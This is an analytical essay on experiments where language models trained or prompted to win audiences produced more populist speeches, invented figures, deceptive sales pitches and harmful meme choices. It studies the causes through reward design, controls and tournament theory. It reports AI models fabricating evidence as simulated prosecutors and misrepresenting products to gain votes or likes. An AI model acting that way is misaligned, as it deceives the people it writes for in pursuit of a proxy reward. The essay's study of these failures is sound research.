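# Varying the reward to find what drives extreme content when AI models compete for an audience

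## The question and the terms

Companies, election campaigns and people who post for a living use large language models to write for an audience, and they can tune a model on the audience's reactions, such as which advert sold, which speech won votes or which post drew likes. In several recent experiments, models that researchers tuned or instructed along these lines produced more false, populist or harmful messages than before. The reason is less clear, because competing for an audience involves several things at once. To find the cause, researchers need to change one of these at a time and see whether the content changes too.

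In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave a language model the biography of a candidate for the US Congress and told it to write a one-paragraph campaign speech, as compelling as possible but faithful to the biography. The model wrote two drafts. A second language model then played twenty voters, each based on a short character sketch, and each voter picked a draft. El and Zou trained the first model to imitate the drafts that the majority preferred for 1,024 candidates. Before training, one speech praised its candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the speech for the same candidate was about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Over a new set of candidates, the share of speeches with populist language rose from 26.69% to 30.01% in one of the two models they trained, although nobody had asked for populism.

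Which part of the competition caused this? The paper's title suggests rivalry, since "Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a trap in which competitors give up one value after another to get ahead. In the passage that Alignment Forum's *Moloch* reproduces, everyone's relative status ends up "about the same as before" while their absolute status is worse. But the voters' choice involved more than rivalry. A draft had to please voters, only those twenty voters counted, and none of them checked it against the biography. The model also went through an extra round of training, which can change a model's behaviour whatever the training text contains. In Alexander's trap, competitors who refuse the trade also "die out", but no model in the election experiment faced removal.

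### Notation

An audience gives each message m a score s(m), such as the share of voters who would back it or the number of likes it gets. The message's true value u(m) is how accurate and useful it is to the people who read it, whether or not they enjoy it. The reward r is the number that training increases. Three rules for setting r matter here.

- Relative reward: r = 1 if s(m) exceeds the rival's score, and r = 0 otherwise.
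- Absolute reward: r = s(m), whatever any rival does.
- Accuracy reward: r = a measure of u(m), for example the share of a message's claims that a fact-checker confirms.

El and Zou's procedure fits the relative rule. The draft they kept had r = 1, the one they rejected had r = 0, and each draft's rival was the same model's other draft. Voters only compared drafts, so even s(m) was a share of a head-to-head vote. An experiment with an absolute reward needs an audience that judges each message alone.

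The relative and absolute rules both use s(m), a proxy for u(m), so removing the ranking leaves the proxy in place. An experimenter can also remove s(m) and keep the ranking, by rewarding the more accurate of two messages. A fact-checker's count is also an imperfect proxy, because it leaves out much of what makes a message useful, but it should be closer to u(m) than applause is.

### Five candidate causes

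Each candidate cause is useful only if it could turn out to be false. If relative standing causes the drift, a model rewarded for beating a rival will produce more extreme content than a model rewarded for its plain score, given the same audience and otherwise identical training. If both models drift equally, the claim is false.

Proxy misspecification means rewarding something measurable that differs from what people want. It predicts drift even with no rival present, and less drift once r measures u(m). Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as a prosecutor before a simulated juror, using records of historical London trials. They rewarded the models for how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose to more than four times its earlier level, even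 though there was no opposing advocate. Fabrication can therefore rise without a rival, but a design without rivals cannot show whether adding one would make it worse.

The claim about audience composition is that the same reward produces different drift when different people judge. El and Zou have some evidence of this. When they described their voters by age, income and similar facts instead of by character sketches, populist language still increased, but election disinformation no longer rose on average.

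A survival rule is a stated threat of removal. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had language models choose memes to post in a simulated online community, and told some of the models that they would be removed from the simulation if they missed an upvote target. The claim to test is that models make more harmful choices under this threat than with the same target alone. If the target alone leads to as many harmful choices, the threat is not the cause.

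The most mundane possible explanation is that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a chosen set of texts, is itself damaging. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several cases in which harmless training data weakened a model's safety behaviour, including one where the data were grade-school maths problems. If so, the voters' taste for populism did not cause the drift, and a model trained on drafts that nobody had voted on would have drifted as far.

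In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) show how easily this can mislead. They fine-tuned a model on posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents do the posting, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the strongest of three training settings, its score fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on an equally large sample of Reddit posts lowered the score to 21.4%, so about 15 of the 18 points lost had nothing to do with AI agents. Without that comparison, the drop would have looked like proof that agents' posts make models untruthful. In the weakest setting, the Reddit posts lowered the score slightly more than the Moltbook posts did.

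El and Zou compared their trained models with the untrained ones, but did not train a model on randomly chosen drafts. The 3.3-point rise they found in populist speeches therefore includes any effect that training on drafts has regardless of how the drafts are chosen. This effect is probably smaller than in the Moltbook case, because the model was imitating its own drafts rather than strangers' posts, but El and Zou did not measure it.

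These causes can also interact. A ranking may do little harm when the audience rewards accuracy and a great deal when it rewards outrage. A list of separate causes would leave out this possibility, but a factorial experiment can test for it by varying the causes together.

### Arms, controls and interactions

An arm is one condition of an experiment. A control is an arm that leaves out only the feature being tested. The Reddit model was the control for Brach and colleagues. Confounding occurs when two features change together, so nobody can tell which one changed the result.

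Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, when they tested whether larger models are more persuasive. Among models they had given identical chat training, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 1.83 percentage point increase in persuasion. Among commercial models, which differ in both size and training, the increase was 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.18 to 1.85. Size may matter just as much among commercial models, but we can't tell from this comparison because training varies too.

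A factorial experiment avoids the problem by running every combination of the features. The invented numbers below are the share of messages with extreme content after each of four kinds of training.

| What the reward measures | Absolute reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Audience score, s(m) | 16% | 24% |
| Accuracy, a measure of u(m) | 10% | 12% |

A main effect is the average difference that one feature makes across the settings of the other. Moving from absolute to relative reward (ranking) adds 8 points when the reward is based on the audience's score and 2 when it is based on accuracy, so the main effect of ranking is 5 points. Moving from accuracy to audience score adds 6 points without ranking and 12 with it, so its main effect is 9 points.

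Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In this invented example, ranking adds 8 points in one row and 2 in the other, so the interaction is 6 points. The average effect of 5 points is correct, but it hides the fact that most of the harm occurs when the ranking is based on applause.

Suppose an experimenter had run only two of the four arms, a model ranked on votes and a model rewarded with a plain accuracy score. The results would be 24% and 10%, and no analysis could show how much of the 14-point gap came from the ranking and how much from the proxy. If a control trained on randomly chosen drafts also produced 10%, then the model with the plain accuracy reward had not drifted beyond the ordinary side effects of training.

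Hackenburg and colleagues ran an experiment with this design, measuring persuasion among British adults. One feature was fine-tuning on about 9,000 conversations that had already persuaded people. The other was a reward model, a second model that predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade most and sent it. The reward model had a main effect of 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The interaction was not significant, so they found no sign that either method worked better when combined with the other.

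Researchers cannot always assign the feature they want to study. Wei and colleagues wanted to know which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the models partly chose their own strategies, and some trials had stronger evidence. They therefore subtracted the average for each trial and for each combination of model and prompt before computing correlations. Such an adjustment deals only with confounders that researchers have identified, while random assignment also deals with unidentified ones.

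### What counts as extreme

"Extreme content" includes divisiveness and falsehood, which need not occur together. A speech that attacks an opponent for a vote he really cast may be divisive but true, and a calm, centrist speech can invent a fall in unemployment. An experiment that measures only divisiveness or only falsehood can miss the other completely.

El and Zou measured populism by having another language model judge whether a speech used charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". Candidates of any party can use those phrases, so the measure does not show whether a speech is left-wing or right-wing. Their election disinformation measure flags any number or statistic missing from the source biography, so it counts correct figures from elsewhere as disinformation and misses false claims that contain no numbers. El and Zou accept that populism can express real public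 feeling, but they count it as a failure because they think it oversimplifies, erodes trust in institutions and sets groups against each other. That is a political judgement, and a reader who rejects it can still take the invented statistics seriously.

Wei and colleagues separate fabrication, which introduces evidence absent from the trial record, from misrepresentation, which distorts evidence that is in it. Identifying either one means comparing a message with a source text. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate claims against what is known about the world, which comes closer to measuring truth in the ordinary sense.

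Sakib and colleagues use a broader category, a "harmful" tier that includes slurs, mockery of disability or religion, fabricated claims about public figures, and jokes that advocate harm. When models choose from this tier more often, readers can't tell from the total whether the models became more hateful or more dishonest. The researchers also sorted 380 of these choices by hand and judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

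The judges in these studies looked at single messages or choices made for a set task, so none of the studies measures a lasting ideology in a model. A model that writes "the radical progressive left" into a speech for a conservative candidate has learned something about what wins votes from a particular group of simulated voters. To show that it had acquired a political outlook, someone would have to question it on a range of political subjects outside the campaign.

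### Changing the weights or changing the instructions

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, while a prompt, the written instruction that comes with a task, does not. El and Zou changed the weights, as did Wei and colleagues, but Sakib and colleagues changed only the prompt.

The competing models in *MemeEconomy* were not fine-tuned, so side effects of fine-tuning cannot explain the results. The models also received no reward in the sense of r above, since the upvotes were only words and numbers in a prompt. The rate of harmful memes was higher from the start and did not rise steadily over the rounds. Sakib and colleagues infer that the models already expected edgy content to do well. The experiment is informative about the tendencies models have when they enter a competition, but much less so about what they would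 learn from competing.

Fine-tuning also has a more lasting effect than a prompt. An operator can delete a sentence about elimination from a prompt, but a fine-tuned model's new behavior continues on the next task. The models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick the most promising reply from a batch, without changing the weights of the model that wrote the replies. An audience's preferences can therefore shape the final text through training, instructions or selection among drafts. If two experimental arms use different methods, they differ in more than their reward.

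## The sales, election and social-media experiments

Besides election speeches, El and Zou had models write sales pitches for Amazon products and social-media posts based on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts called for both success and honesty. A pitch had to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description", and a post had to attract likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

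Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the messages. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty characters, based on sketches from a dataset of popular films. The characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They chose between candidates for Congress, between smartwatch pitches and between posts about a bombing. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a 2026 summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the use of so few simulated people a significant limitation. That criticism seems fair, since each vote is one model's guess about what a film character would like.

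### Two ways to train on the votes

The simpler method, which produced the populist speeches described earlier, is rejection fine-tuning (RFT). The model trains on whichever of its two drafts won the vote. Write x for the prompt and source text, m⁺ for the winning draft, and π(m⁺ | x) for the probability that the model writes m⁺ when given x. Training then lowers this quantity, called the loss:

L_RFT = − average of log π(m⁺ | x)

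Lowering the loss makes the winning drafts more probable. The formula doesn't include the losing draft, so the model learns to imitate winners but is not directly trained to avoid losing drafts. The formula also omits the margin of victory, so a draft that won by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that won by 20 to 0.

Text feedback (TFB) adds a second exercise. The characters also write down what they think of the two drafts, and the model learns to predict those comments. If t is one character's comment and m₁ and m₂ are the drafts, the loss becomes:

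L_TFB = L_RFT − λ × average of log π(t | x, m₁, m₂)

λ sets how much the second exercise counts. In the sales task, the prompt for this exercise contains the product's title and description along with both pitches, and the correct answer is the simulated shopper's comment. A comment can include the reason for the vote, whereas the vote alone gives the model one bit of information about a pair of drafts.

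El and Zou measured success by having the trained and untrained versions of a model write about the same new source texts and letting the characters choose between the results. The excess win rate is the trained version's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. They measured harm by giving each message to a larger model, gpt-4o, with a probe, which is a prompt to check whether the message shows a particular fault.

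### Win rates and harm rates

The table gives each trained model's excess win rate alongside the share of its messages that the probes flagged before and after training. "Falsehood" means misrepresentation in the sales task and invented figures in the other two. The last column shows populist language for elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour for social media.

| Task, model and method | Excess win rate (points) | Falsehood | Populism or unsafe encouragement |
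|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, RFT | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | |
| Sales, Qwen, TFB | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | |
| Sales, Llama, RFT | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | |
| Sales, Llama, TFB | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | |
| Elections, Qwen, RFT | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections, Qwen, TFB | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama, RFT | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
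| Elections, Llama, TFB | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen, RFT | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen, TFB | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama, RFT | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media, Llama, TFB | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Eighteen of the twenty harm rates rose. The two that fell were both for Llama's social-media posts, which contained fewer invented figures after training but still won more likes. In contrast, nearly three times as many of Qwen's posts contained invented figures after TFB.

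The sales results do not fit a trade-off between success and honesty, because the models that gained most with shoppers did not have the largest increases in misrepresentation. RFT gave Qwen almost no advantage with shoppers but raised its misrepresentation rate by more than half. Llama gained over six points from the same method, and its rate hardly changed. El and Zou plot some cases in which success and harm rise together, but they describe those cases as cherry-picked.

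TFB was also not reliably better than RFT at winning. When the two trained versions of Qwen competed directly over posts, the TFB version was 3.60 points above an even split. In the other five pairings of task and model, the difference was under two points, and in two of them the RFT version won slightly more often. El and Zou also fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini, so that one model both wrote the messages and played the audience. With the film characters as judges, RFT raised the model's excess win rate by 8.08 points in sales and 1.66 in social media, while TFB changed it by 6.38 and −1.00. There is no election result for gpt-4o-mini because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected that job as unsafe.

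Two examples illustrate the harm rates. The untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case did not mention the material. After RFT, the model wrote "high-quality materials", and after TFB it wrote "soft and flexible silicone". The case may well be silicone, but the product description gave no basis for the claim. The second example is a post about an article reporting that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model's post gave no numbers, the RFT model's post gave both correctly, and the TFB model's post put the death toll at 80.

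Qwen's posts were more dishonest after TFB than after RFT, as these examples suggest. But the examples don't reflect its sales pitches overall, which had a lower misrepresentation rate after TFB.

### The figures in the abstract

The paper's abstract reports a gain and at least one harm for each task. Sales rise by 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Vote share rises by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Engagement rises by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

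Only the social-media figures all come from the same model and training method, Qwen after TFB. Both sales figures come from Llama, but the 6.3% is after RFT and the 14.0% is after TFB. In the election results, the 4.9% gain comes from Llama after TFB, while both harm figures come from Qwen after RFT.

The harm remains when the gains and harms come from the same model and training method. Llama after TFB gained 5.9 points in sales with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, which is close to the published pair. In the election task, it gained 4.9 points with 26.2% more disinformation, which is higher than the abstract's figure, and 8.5% more populism, which is lower. Qwen after RFT, the source of the published harms, gained only 2.4 points. The mismatch is therefore a reporting error that doesn't consistently favour the paper's thesis.

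The mismatch also predates the revision that added a test with human shoppers. The abstract El and Zou released in October 2025 has the same pairs as the one listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the tables behind it already had the mismatch. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* avoids the problem by taking all its figures from Qwen after TFB. On those figures, the sales result looks like a much worse trade-off, because the trained model won 50.5% of the time and misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.27%.

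In each pair, the gain is also measured in percentage points above an even split, while the harm is a change relative to a small starting rate. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation is a rise of 3.1 percentage points, compared with a gain of 7.5 points. The prompt told each simulated shopper to buy one of two products, so the number of purchases was fixed, and a 6.3% increase in sales means that 56.3% of those purchases went to the trained model's pitch.

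### How many messages changed

Each test set had 1,024 items, so Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches to about 27, and Qwen's 16.3% rise in unsafe encouragement is from about 16 posts to 19. With counts this small, a different set of products or articles could easily raise or lower either count by five. The rise in Qwen's invented figures, from 17 posts to 49 after TFB, is much too large to be explained by the choice of articles.

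El and Zou report a spread beside each harm rate, but it comes from repeating the probes three times, so it leaves out any difference in behavior that a second round of training could produce. Even the judge's own variation is noticeable, as it flagged 18 of untrained Llama's pitches in one run and 26 in each of the other two.

Their data allow an unplanned check on the noise. They repeated the experiments with an audience described by demographic facts and measured the untrained models again. The writing prompts never mention the audience, so an untrained model should score about the same both times. Untrained Qwen used populist language in 26.69% of speeches in the first set and 23.92% in the second. This 2.8-point gap is nearly as large as the 3.3-point rise they attribute to RFT in the first experiment.

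The populism finding is more secure under this check than most. After each of Qwen's four training runs in the election task, one for each combination of method and audience, its populism rate was between 29% and 30.1%, above both untrained measurements. The election disinformation finding is less secure, because one of the four trained versions had a rate of 5.79%, which is between Qwen's two untrained rates of 5.70% and 6.58%.

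### Checking the judge

To check the probes' accuracy, El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, ten positive and ten negative for each of five probes. They compared each probe's results with these labels using the F1 score, which is 1 when a probe catches every real case and raises no false alarms. Four of the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.91. The probe for unsafe encouragement scored 0.75 because it missed four of the ten messages labelled unsafe.

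A balanced sample like this can show whether a probe works at all, but it is less useful when the harm is rare. Suppose 1% of Qwen's pitches misrepresent the product. A judge that also wrongly flags 1% of the honest pitches would report about 2%, and half of its flags would be mistakes. In the misrepresentation check, the judge made no false alarms on ten honest pitches, but that is far too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from zero.

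False alarms matter mainly if training changes how often they occur, because otherwise they would raise the rates before and after by the same amount. Training changes the style of the messages. If the trained model writes more enthusiastically and gpt-4o tends to mistake enthusiasm for deception, the measured rate will rise even if honesty stays the same. The misrepresentation probe makes this more likely because it asks, in language borrowed from Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, whether the pitch recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. Asking directly whether each claim appears in the product description would leave less to the judge's interpretation.

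### The test with human shoppers

Simulated shoppers may not have the same preferences as real ones. In the revised paper, El and Zou recruited forty people online and showed them pairs of descriptions of the same product, one from a trained model and one from its untrained version. One group of twenty judged 25 pairs and the other judged 24. After removing one person from each group for failing an attention check, they had 925 answers, of which 520 (56.2%) favoured the trained model. This is about the same as Llama's win rate with the simulated shoppers.

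The published probability that a difference this large would arise by chance is about 1 in 6,400. This calculation treats the 925 answers as independent, although they come from 38 people and 49 products. If one description in a pair is obviously better, the nineteen people who see that pair will tend to agree, so their answers carry much less information than answers about nineteen separate products would. With a correlation of 0.1 between people's answers about the same pair, the standard error would grow from 1.6 points to about 2.7. The result would still be more than two standard errors from an even split, so human shoppers probably did prefer the trained model's writing, but the evidence is weaker than the published probability suggests.

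The test measured only which descriptions people preferred. It shows that a model can learn from gpt-4o-mini's votes to write descriptions that people like. Showing that people like them *because* of the misrepresentation would require comparing how the false and accurate descriptions did. Most of the gain must have another source, because the probe flagged fewer than 3% of Llama's pitches after RFT. Even if those pitches had won every vote, they could not account for a gain of six points.

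### How much can selection explain?

RFT works by selection, and there is a limit to how much one round of selection can do. Suppose a share p of the model's drafts are false, and that a false draft beats a true one with probability w. With two independent drafts, there are three cases:

- Both drafts are false, with probability p². The kept draft is certain to be false.
- One is false and one is true, with probability 2p(1 − p). The kept draft is false with probability w.
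- Both are true, and so is the kept draft.

The share of kept drafts that are false is therefore

K = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

If the audience is indifferent to falsehood, w is 0.5 and K equals p, so selection has no effect on the rate of false drafts. If p is 2% and the false draft wins 60% of the time, K is 2.4%. Even if the false draft always wins, K is 2p − p², or slightly under 4%. One round of choosing between two drafts can therefore at most double the rate of a fault. This limit holds even if the drafts are not independent, because a false draft can be kept only if at least one of the two is false.

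If a trained model reproduces the kept drafts perfectly, its new rate of falsehood will be K. Under that assumption, solving the formula for w gives the value that would explain the rates measured before and after RFT.

| Fault | w needed for Qwen | w needed for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Invented figures in speeches | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Populist language in speeches | 0.58 | 0.54 |
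| Invented figures in posts | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Most of these values are believable. An audience that chose the populist speech 58% of the time, when only one of the two was populist, would produce the whole rise in Qwen's populism. Llama's 0.42 for posts would mean that readers slightly preferred the post without invented figures. El and Zou could test this with the votes they already have, by running the probes on the training drafts and counting how often the flagged draft won when only one of the pair was flagged.

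Invented figures in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 3.97% after RFT, a factor of 2.4, when selection should at most have doubled them to about 3.3%. For selection alone to explain the rise, drafts with invented figures would have to win 121% of the time, which is impossible. Something else must have contributed, unless the measurements are off.

Noise could explain how the result exceeded the 3.3% limit. That limit corresponds to about 34 posts, and the measured average was about 41, with the three probe runs giving 33, 38 and 51. The starting rate is just as uncertain, because it depends on 17 posts. When El and Zou measured untrained Qwen again for the second audience, its rate was 2.70%, which would raise the limit to 5.3%. But even a result just within the original limit would require readers to prefer the invented numbers nearly every time. If they preferred them 60% of the time, the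 rate should have reached only 2.0%, or about 20 posts, and noise is a poor explanation for a result twice that size.

The model may also have learned something broader than what the votes selected. Readers may like posts with concrete details, and a model that learns to include more numbers has more chances to get one wrong, even if no reader preferred a wrong number to a right one. The Quetta posts fit this pattern, since the untrained model gave no casualty figures and so could not have misstated them. Measuring how many figures each post contains, and what share of them are wrong, would show whether the trained model had become less careful or only more specific. Training can also make a style more common in the model's output than in the training texts, in which case the limit on K no longer applies to that output.

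Fine-tuning may also have side effects unrelated to the votes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied models whose behaviour worsened well outside the task they were trained on, and concluded that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved. Something similar could have made Qwen less faithful to its sources here. However, RFT on the second audience's votes slightly lowered Qwen's rate of invented figures in posts, from 2.70% to 2.38%. If fine-tuning on a model's own drafts always made it invent figures, that rate should have risen too.

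TFB is harder to analyse this way because the model trains on the audience's comments as well as the winning drafts, and the formula for K describes only the drafts. The rise to 4.79% after TFB could come from the comments, from the same causes as the RFT result, or from both.

### Comparisons that El and Zou did not make

El and Zou gave the trained and untrained versions of a model the same prompts and source texts, and had the same characters judge both. But the trained version differs from the untrained one in several ways at once: it had extra training, the training used its own drafts, an audience chose those drafts, and the audience chose by comparing them in pairs. The experiment doesn't have the arms needed to separate the effects of these differences.

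The most useful missing arm would train a model on drafts chosen by coin flip instead of by the twenty voters, with everything else unchanged. It would give these results a baseline, as the Reddit posts did for the Moltbook study.

**An arm with an absolute score.** Each character would rate one draft alone, and the training would use that rating.

One arm of the experiment would reward accuracy. The model would still write two drafts, but a fact-checker, instead of the voters, would keep the one with fewer unsupported claims. If the model then invented fewer figures, that would show that contests between drafts do not have to produce falsehood, and it would suggest that the voters' preferences are the problem.

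The experiments also have no arm with an outside rival. In training, a model's drafts compete only with each other, so the model never responds to an opponent that has started to exaggerate. The trained and untrained versions face each other in the final test, but the result does not feed back into training. The race to the bottom that El and Zou warn about would require at least two writers that each adapt to the other's success, and their experiment has one writer and one round.

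These arms would have needed little computing time. El and Zou used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and each training run took one or two hours on one graphics processor. A random-draft control for both models and all three tasks would need six runs, or six to twelve hours of training, compared with about 75 processor-hours for the published experiments.

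## How ranking and absolute scoring differ as rewards

El and Zou's voters chose between two drafts. Replacing that choice with separate ratings might not change the trained model at all. Suppose an audience scores each draft without seeing the other, and gives them 62 and 57. If training keeps the better draft and discards the other, it keeps the same draft whether the reward is relative or absolute, so the model imitates the same text and any drift is the same.

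This equivalence holds only if training uses only which draft won. An experimenter who kept every draft scoring above 60 would get a different training set, since some prompts would supply both drafts and others neither. How the experimenter combines the audience's opinions also matters. Suppose eleven of twenty voters rate draft A at 6 and draft B at 5, while the other nine rate A at 2 and B at 9. A wins the vote by 11 to 9, but B has the higher average, 6.8 against 4.2. Switching from votes to average ratings gives strong feelings more weight, and that alone could change the results.

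Rivalry can matter only if the model has an opponent other than itself, or if the audience's opinion of one message depends on the other message. El and Zou's training had no outside opponent, but their voters read both drafts together, so one draft may have affected how they saw the other.

### Gambling when behind

Suppose a model is choosing between two posts. The safe post always scores 50. The extreme post scores 80 with probability 0.4 and 20 otherwise, so its average is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. An absolute reward favours the safe post. Under a relative reward, the better choice depends on the rival's score.

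| Rival's score | Safe post wins | Extreme post wins |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 45 | 100% | 40% |
| 55 | 0% | 40% |
| 85 | 0% | 0% |

Against a rival that scores 55, the safe post always loses, so the extreme post's 40% chance of winning is the best available. Ranking treats a loss by 35 points the same as a loss by 5, so a model that would lose anyway risks nothing by choosing the extreme post. If the rival scores 45, the safe post is certain to win and the extreme post only adds a risk of losing. Ranking should therefore push models that are behind towards extremes. Averaging over all models would dilute this effect, because those that are ahead have no reason to leave the safe post.

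The model also needs evidence that it is behind. Suppose it cannot see the rival's score and is behind with probability b. The safe post then wins with probability 1 − b and the extreme post with probability 0.4, so the extreme post is the better choice only if b is above 0.6. Two evenly matched writers would each be behind with probability 0.5, so both would choose the safe post.

The leader may also choose the extreme post, though. Suppose the trailing writer scores 5 points less than the leader with either kind of post, and the two extreme posts succeed or fail independently. If the trailing writer chooses the extreme post, the leader wins 60% of the time with the safe post and 76% with the extreme one. But if the leader chooses the extreme post, the trailing writer does better with the safe one, which wins whenever the leader's post fails. In equilibrium, neither can gain by choosing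 the extreme post more or less often. The trailing writer then chooses it about 79% of the time and the leader about 53%, whereas neither would choose it with an absolute reward.

Nieken and Sliwka (2010) analysed this kind of choice for two players in *Risk-taking tournaments* and found that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the two risky outcomes are correlated. In the example above, if the extreme posts always succeeded or failed together, a leader who copied the trailing writer's gamble would win every time. Nieken and Sliwka's laboratory subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

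Economists call pay by rank a tournament. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that it can be as efficient as pay by output if workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let workers choose how much their output varied as well as its average level. In the only equilibrium, they took too much risk and put in little effort, because extra effort does little to change who wins when luck decides most of the result. A language model has no effort to save unless its training penalises something like length, so this result applies to models less directly than the example of a writer who is behind does. Hvide's remedy was to give the top prize to the most moderate output, which in his model can sustain both high effort and low risk.

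People gamble less than Hvide's model implies. In *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (2010), players put in less effort when luck mattered more, as predicted, but did not learn to choose the riskier option. *Risk Taking and Investing in Electoral Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2009) reports that only about half of them chose it, though in theory everyone should have. Kräkel and colleagues ran their own experiment modelled on an election, in which a challenger chose how much luck would matter and both candidates then decided how much to spend. When the choice of risk affected only the chance of winning, and not how much either side should spend, most of the stronger challengers chose low risk, as predicted. The experiment did not test weaker challengers, for whom gambling was always the best option in theory.

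Players' beliefs about their position can matter as much as their actual position. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that players who each wrongly think they are the favourite can take less risk than realistic ones. Telling a model that it is losing might therefore change its choices even if it is not losing.

A risky message also isn't necessarily extreme. Kräkel and colleagues give two examples of risk-taking by challengers for the US presidency. Robert Dole promised in 1996 to change the Constitution to restrict the rights of illegal immigrants' children, and Walter Mondale announced tax increases in 1984 to signal honesty. A trailing candidate has reason to choose a message that might do unusually well, but this leads to populism or falsehood only if those are the risky options. El and Zou's results fit an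 audience that slightly preferred populism, so populism may have been the safer choice with their voters.

Training can also favor gambling without any rival if it keeps the best of many drafts. Suppose a fifth of a model's drafts are the extreme post and the rest are the safe one. Keeping the better of two drafts lowers the extreme share from 20% to about 17%, because most of the gambles fail. Keeping the best of eight raises it to about 49%, because eight drafts have a good chance of including an extreme post that scored 80, which beats every safe post. The same draft is best under the relative and absolute rules, so this drift would occur under both. An experimenter who sampled more drafts in one arm than in the other could mistake the drift for an effect of ranking.

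### Contrast, attacks and a rising bar

Readers who see several messages at once may favour the one that stands out. Suppose a calm post scores 60 and an angry post 55 when each is seen alone, but a post gains 10 points if all the others on the page have the opposite tone. An angry post would then come first on a page of calm posts, with 65, and a calm post would come first on a page of angry ones, with 70. Contrast would therefore reward extreme content only while most rivals are moderate, and the drift toward extreme content should level off as such posts become common. El and Zou could look for contrast effects without training another model by asking each simulated voter to rate the drafts separately, then counting how often voters had chosen the draft they rated lower.

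Ranking also gives a model a reason to attack its rival, because taking 10 points off the rival's score helps as much as adding 10 to its own. Under an absolute reward, lowering a rival's score doesn't increase the model's reward, so an attack helps only if the audience likes it. The attack on "the radical progressive left" in El and Zou's trained speech could not have hurt the rival draft, which was a speech for the same candidate. If the attack won votes, it was because the simulated voters liked it.

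People sabotage each other in contests. *Lying in competitive environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2024) reports that Carpenter and colleagues (2010) found more sabotage in contests, and that Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) found more of it when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes was larger. Benistant and Villeval (2019) ran a two-player contest in which people lied roughly as much when a lie lowered the opponent's score as when it raised their own. One would expect this if players cared only about the difference between the scores.

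A rival's improvement can also raise the score a model needs to win. Suppose a writer can exaggerate in steps. The first step adds 6 points to a post's score, the second adds 3, the third adds 1, and later steps add nothing. Fact-checkers deduct 2 points from the writer's pay for each step. If pay otherwise equals the score, the writer stops after two steps, because the third would gain 1 point and lose 2.

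Suppose that a win earns 40 points and a tie earns each writer 20. If two equally good writers have both stopped at two steps, either can take a third and win outright, gaining 20 points and losing 2. The other then has to follow, and they tie again with 2 points less each. Scott Alexander describes this trap in his account of Moloch. But if a win earned only 3 points, even the first step would gain 1.5 points and lose 2, so ranking would produce *less* exaggeration than an absolute reward. Which reward produces more exaggeration therefore depends on the size of the prize.

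The race also requires a rival who can exaggerate. Dato and colleagues describe an experiment by Benistant and colleagues (2021) in which people lied more in a contest than when their pay depended only on their own result, but only if both contestants could lie.

### Paying people by rank or by output

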